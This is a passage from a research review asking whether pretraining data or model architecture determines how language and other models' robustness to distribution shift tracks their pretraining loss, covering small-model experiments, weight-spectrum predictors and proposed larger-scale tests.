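Experiments on small models provide some independent support. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with 4 million to 268 million parameters on FineWeb-Edu. They randomised the number of layers and other design choices, and compared two positions for the normalisation steps that keep a network's internal signals at a similar scale. On several tests, accuracy followed the same trend with pretraining loss regardless of the design. They conclude that researchers can compare architectures by how much compute they need to reach a given loss, as long as the pretraining data stay the same.

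*Capability Salience Vector* (2025) reports results for two series of models with the InternLM2.5 architecture but different pretraining data. At equal computing budgets, the two series performed differently on HellaSwag and other tests. This shows that data matter, but equal budgets don't imply equal losses, so the two series might still lie on one curve of performance against loss.

Curves for task scores are also less regular than curves for losses. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly with pretraining loss on only 18. They also compared two studies that both trained models on C4. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores improved smoothly in one study but rose and fell in the other. The studies used different architectures, question formats and numbers of answer choices, so it's unclear which difference was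 responsible. The same pretraining data may therefore give different curves if researchers set up the test differently.

Changing the training procedure may also move the curve. Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Saunshi and colleagues, who started with a shallow network and gradually added layers, initialising them from the smaller model. This markedly changed the relationship between a model's loss and its accuracy on other tasks. The result matters because Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained all their models with the same objective, predicting the next token.

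The parallel with image models is therefore incomplete. Fang and colleagues tested the effect of CLIP's training objective as well as its data. Experiments with Llama and Mamba rule out a large effect of architecture, but can't show whether models trained on the same text with different objectives would share a curve. Awadalla and colleagues included models with several objectives, but compared them after fine-tuning, which might have removed any differences.

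The language experiments also don't show which property of the data moves the curve. FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages chosen for educational value, and models trained on it do best on the science and exam questions in the table, though not on HellaSwag. This may be because the text resembles those questions, much as LAION's drawings resemble the images in ImageNet-Sketch.

### Predicting robustness from a model's weights

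*Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure* (Bae, Yoo and colleagues, October 2026) seems at first to give architecture a larger role. Bae and colleagues tried to predict from a model's weights alone how much accuracy it loses on OOD data, using 116 models of text, images, proteins and other data. A layer of a neural network stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are called singular values. They computed statistics that describe, for example, whether a few large singular values dominate the rest.

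No single statistic worked well for all the models, with an average correlation of only 0.25. Dividing the models into 15 groups by architecture and training strategy, and choosing a statistic for each group, raised the average correlation to 0.82. A higher value of the statistic went with a larger loss of accuracy in some groups and a smaller loss in others.

This is compatible with the claim that data set the trend line. Two architectures may store the same knowledge in different ways, so the same statistic of the weights could mean different things in each, even if the models behave alike. Bae and colleagues also predicted the raw drop in accuracy, which can vary along a single trend line. Their groups differ in data too. Transformers trained to predict the next element of English text, protein sequences and time series form three groups, each with its own statistic. Bae and colleagues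 also report that the variety of the training data can reverse the direction of a prediction.

The predictions may also be less reliable than the correlations suggest. Each group contains only 5 to 16 models, and Bae and colleagues used those models' results to make the final choice of statistic. With five models, an unrelated statistic has about a 13% chance of a rank correlation of at least 0.8 in either direction. With six unrelated statistics, the chance that at least one reaches that level is over half. Bae and colleagues reduced this risk by using theory to narrow the candidates, but they also excluded several models partly because they broke the pattern. In six groups, the number of parameters alone predicted the drop at least as well as the chosen statistic.

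They recorded predictions for three new families of models before testing them, and all three predictions had the right direction. The strongest case is a family of 11 models of brain recordings. The other two predictions each concerned a pair of models, one pair for proteins and one for DNA. The larger model was more robust in both pairs, so predicting robustness from size alone would also have given the right direction.

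Bae and colleagues also tried to reduce the drop directly by keeping only the 64 strongest directions in a language model's features. The drop shrank by 24%, while the models kept 87.5% of their ID accuracy. For a model with 80% ID accuracy and 60% OOD accuracy, ID accuracy would fall to 70% and OOD accuracy to about 55%. The drop would be smaller, but the model would be worse on both kinds of data, so its relative robustness would be negative.

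Bae and colleagues tested Mamba, Mamba-2 and RWKV models, all trained on The Pile, on the same shift, from an ordinary set of sentence pairs to one designed to expose misleading cues. Plotting these models' OOD accuracy against their ID accuracy would be a more direct test. If pretraining data alone set the trend line, the three architectures should fall on one line. Bae and colleagues report how well each group's statistic ranks its models, which doesn't show whether the architectures share a line.

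### What would settle the question for current models

The models in the controlled experiments were far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, and they were tested before the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or agent. For the leading systems, that training includes instruction tuning, on examples of requests and good responses, and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task.

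At larger scale, a developer could train a transformer and a state-space model on the same text until their losses matched, repeat each run with several random seeds, and compare the models' losses on many separate tests. The claim that pretraining data sets the trend lines would be wrong if the difference between architectures were much larger than the difference between seeds and similar in size to the effect of changing the data. The developer could also add a model trained on a different objective, such as filling in hidden words, but would then need to compare task accuracy, because the models' losses would measure different things.

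Testing the effect of further training would require a separate experiment. Researchers would give the same instruction tuning and reinforcement learning to models pretrained on several datasets, with two architectures for each dataset. Because this training changes how a model writes, loss on web text would be a poor horizontal axis. They could instead use success on familiar tasks as the horizontal axis and success on tasks unlike those used in the further training as the vertical axis. If the models still fell on separate lines according to their pretraining data, the claim would hold for assistants too. If they all moved to one line, as Awadalla and colleagues' fine-tuned models did, the data used in the further training would matter more.
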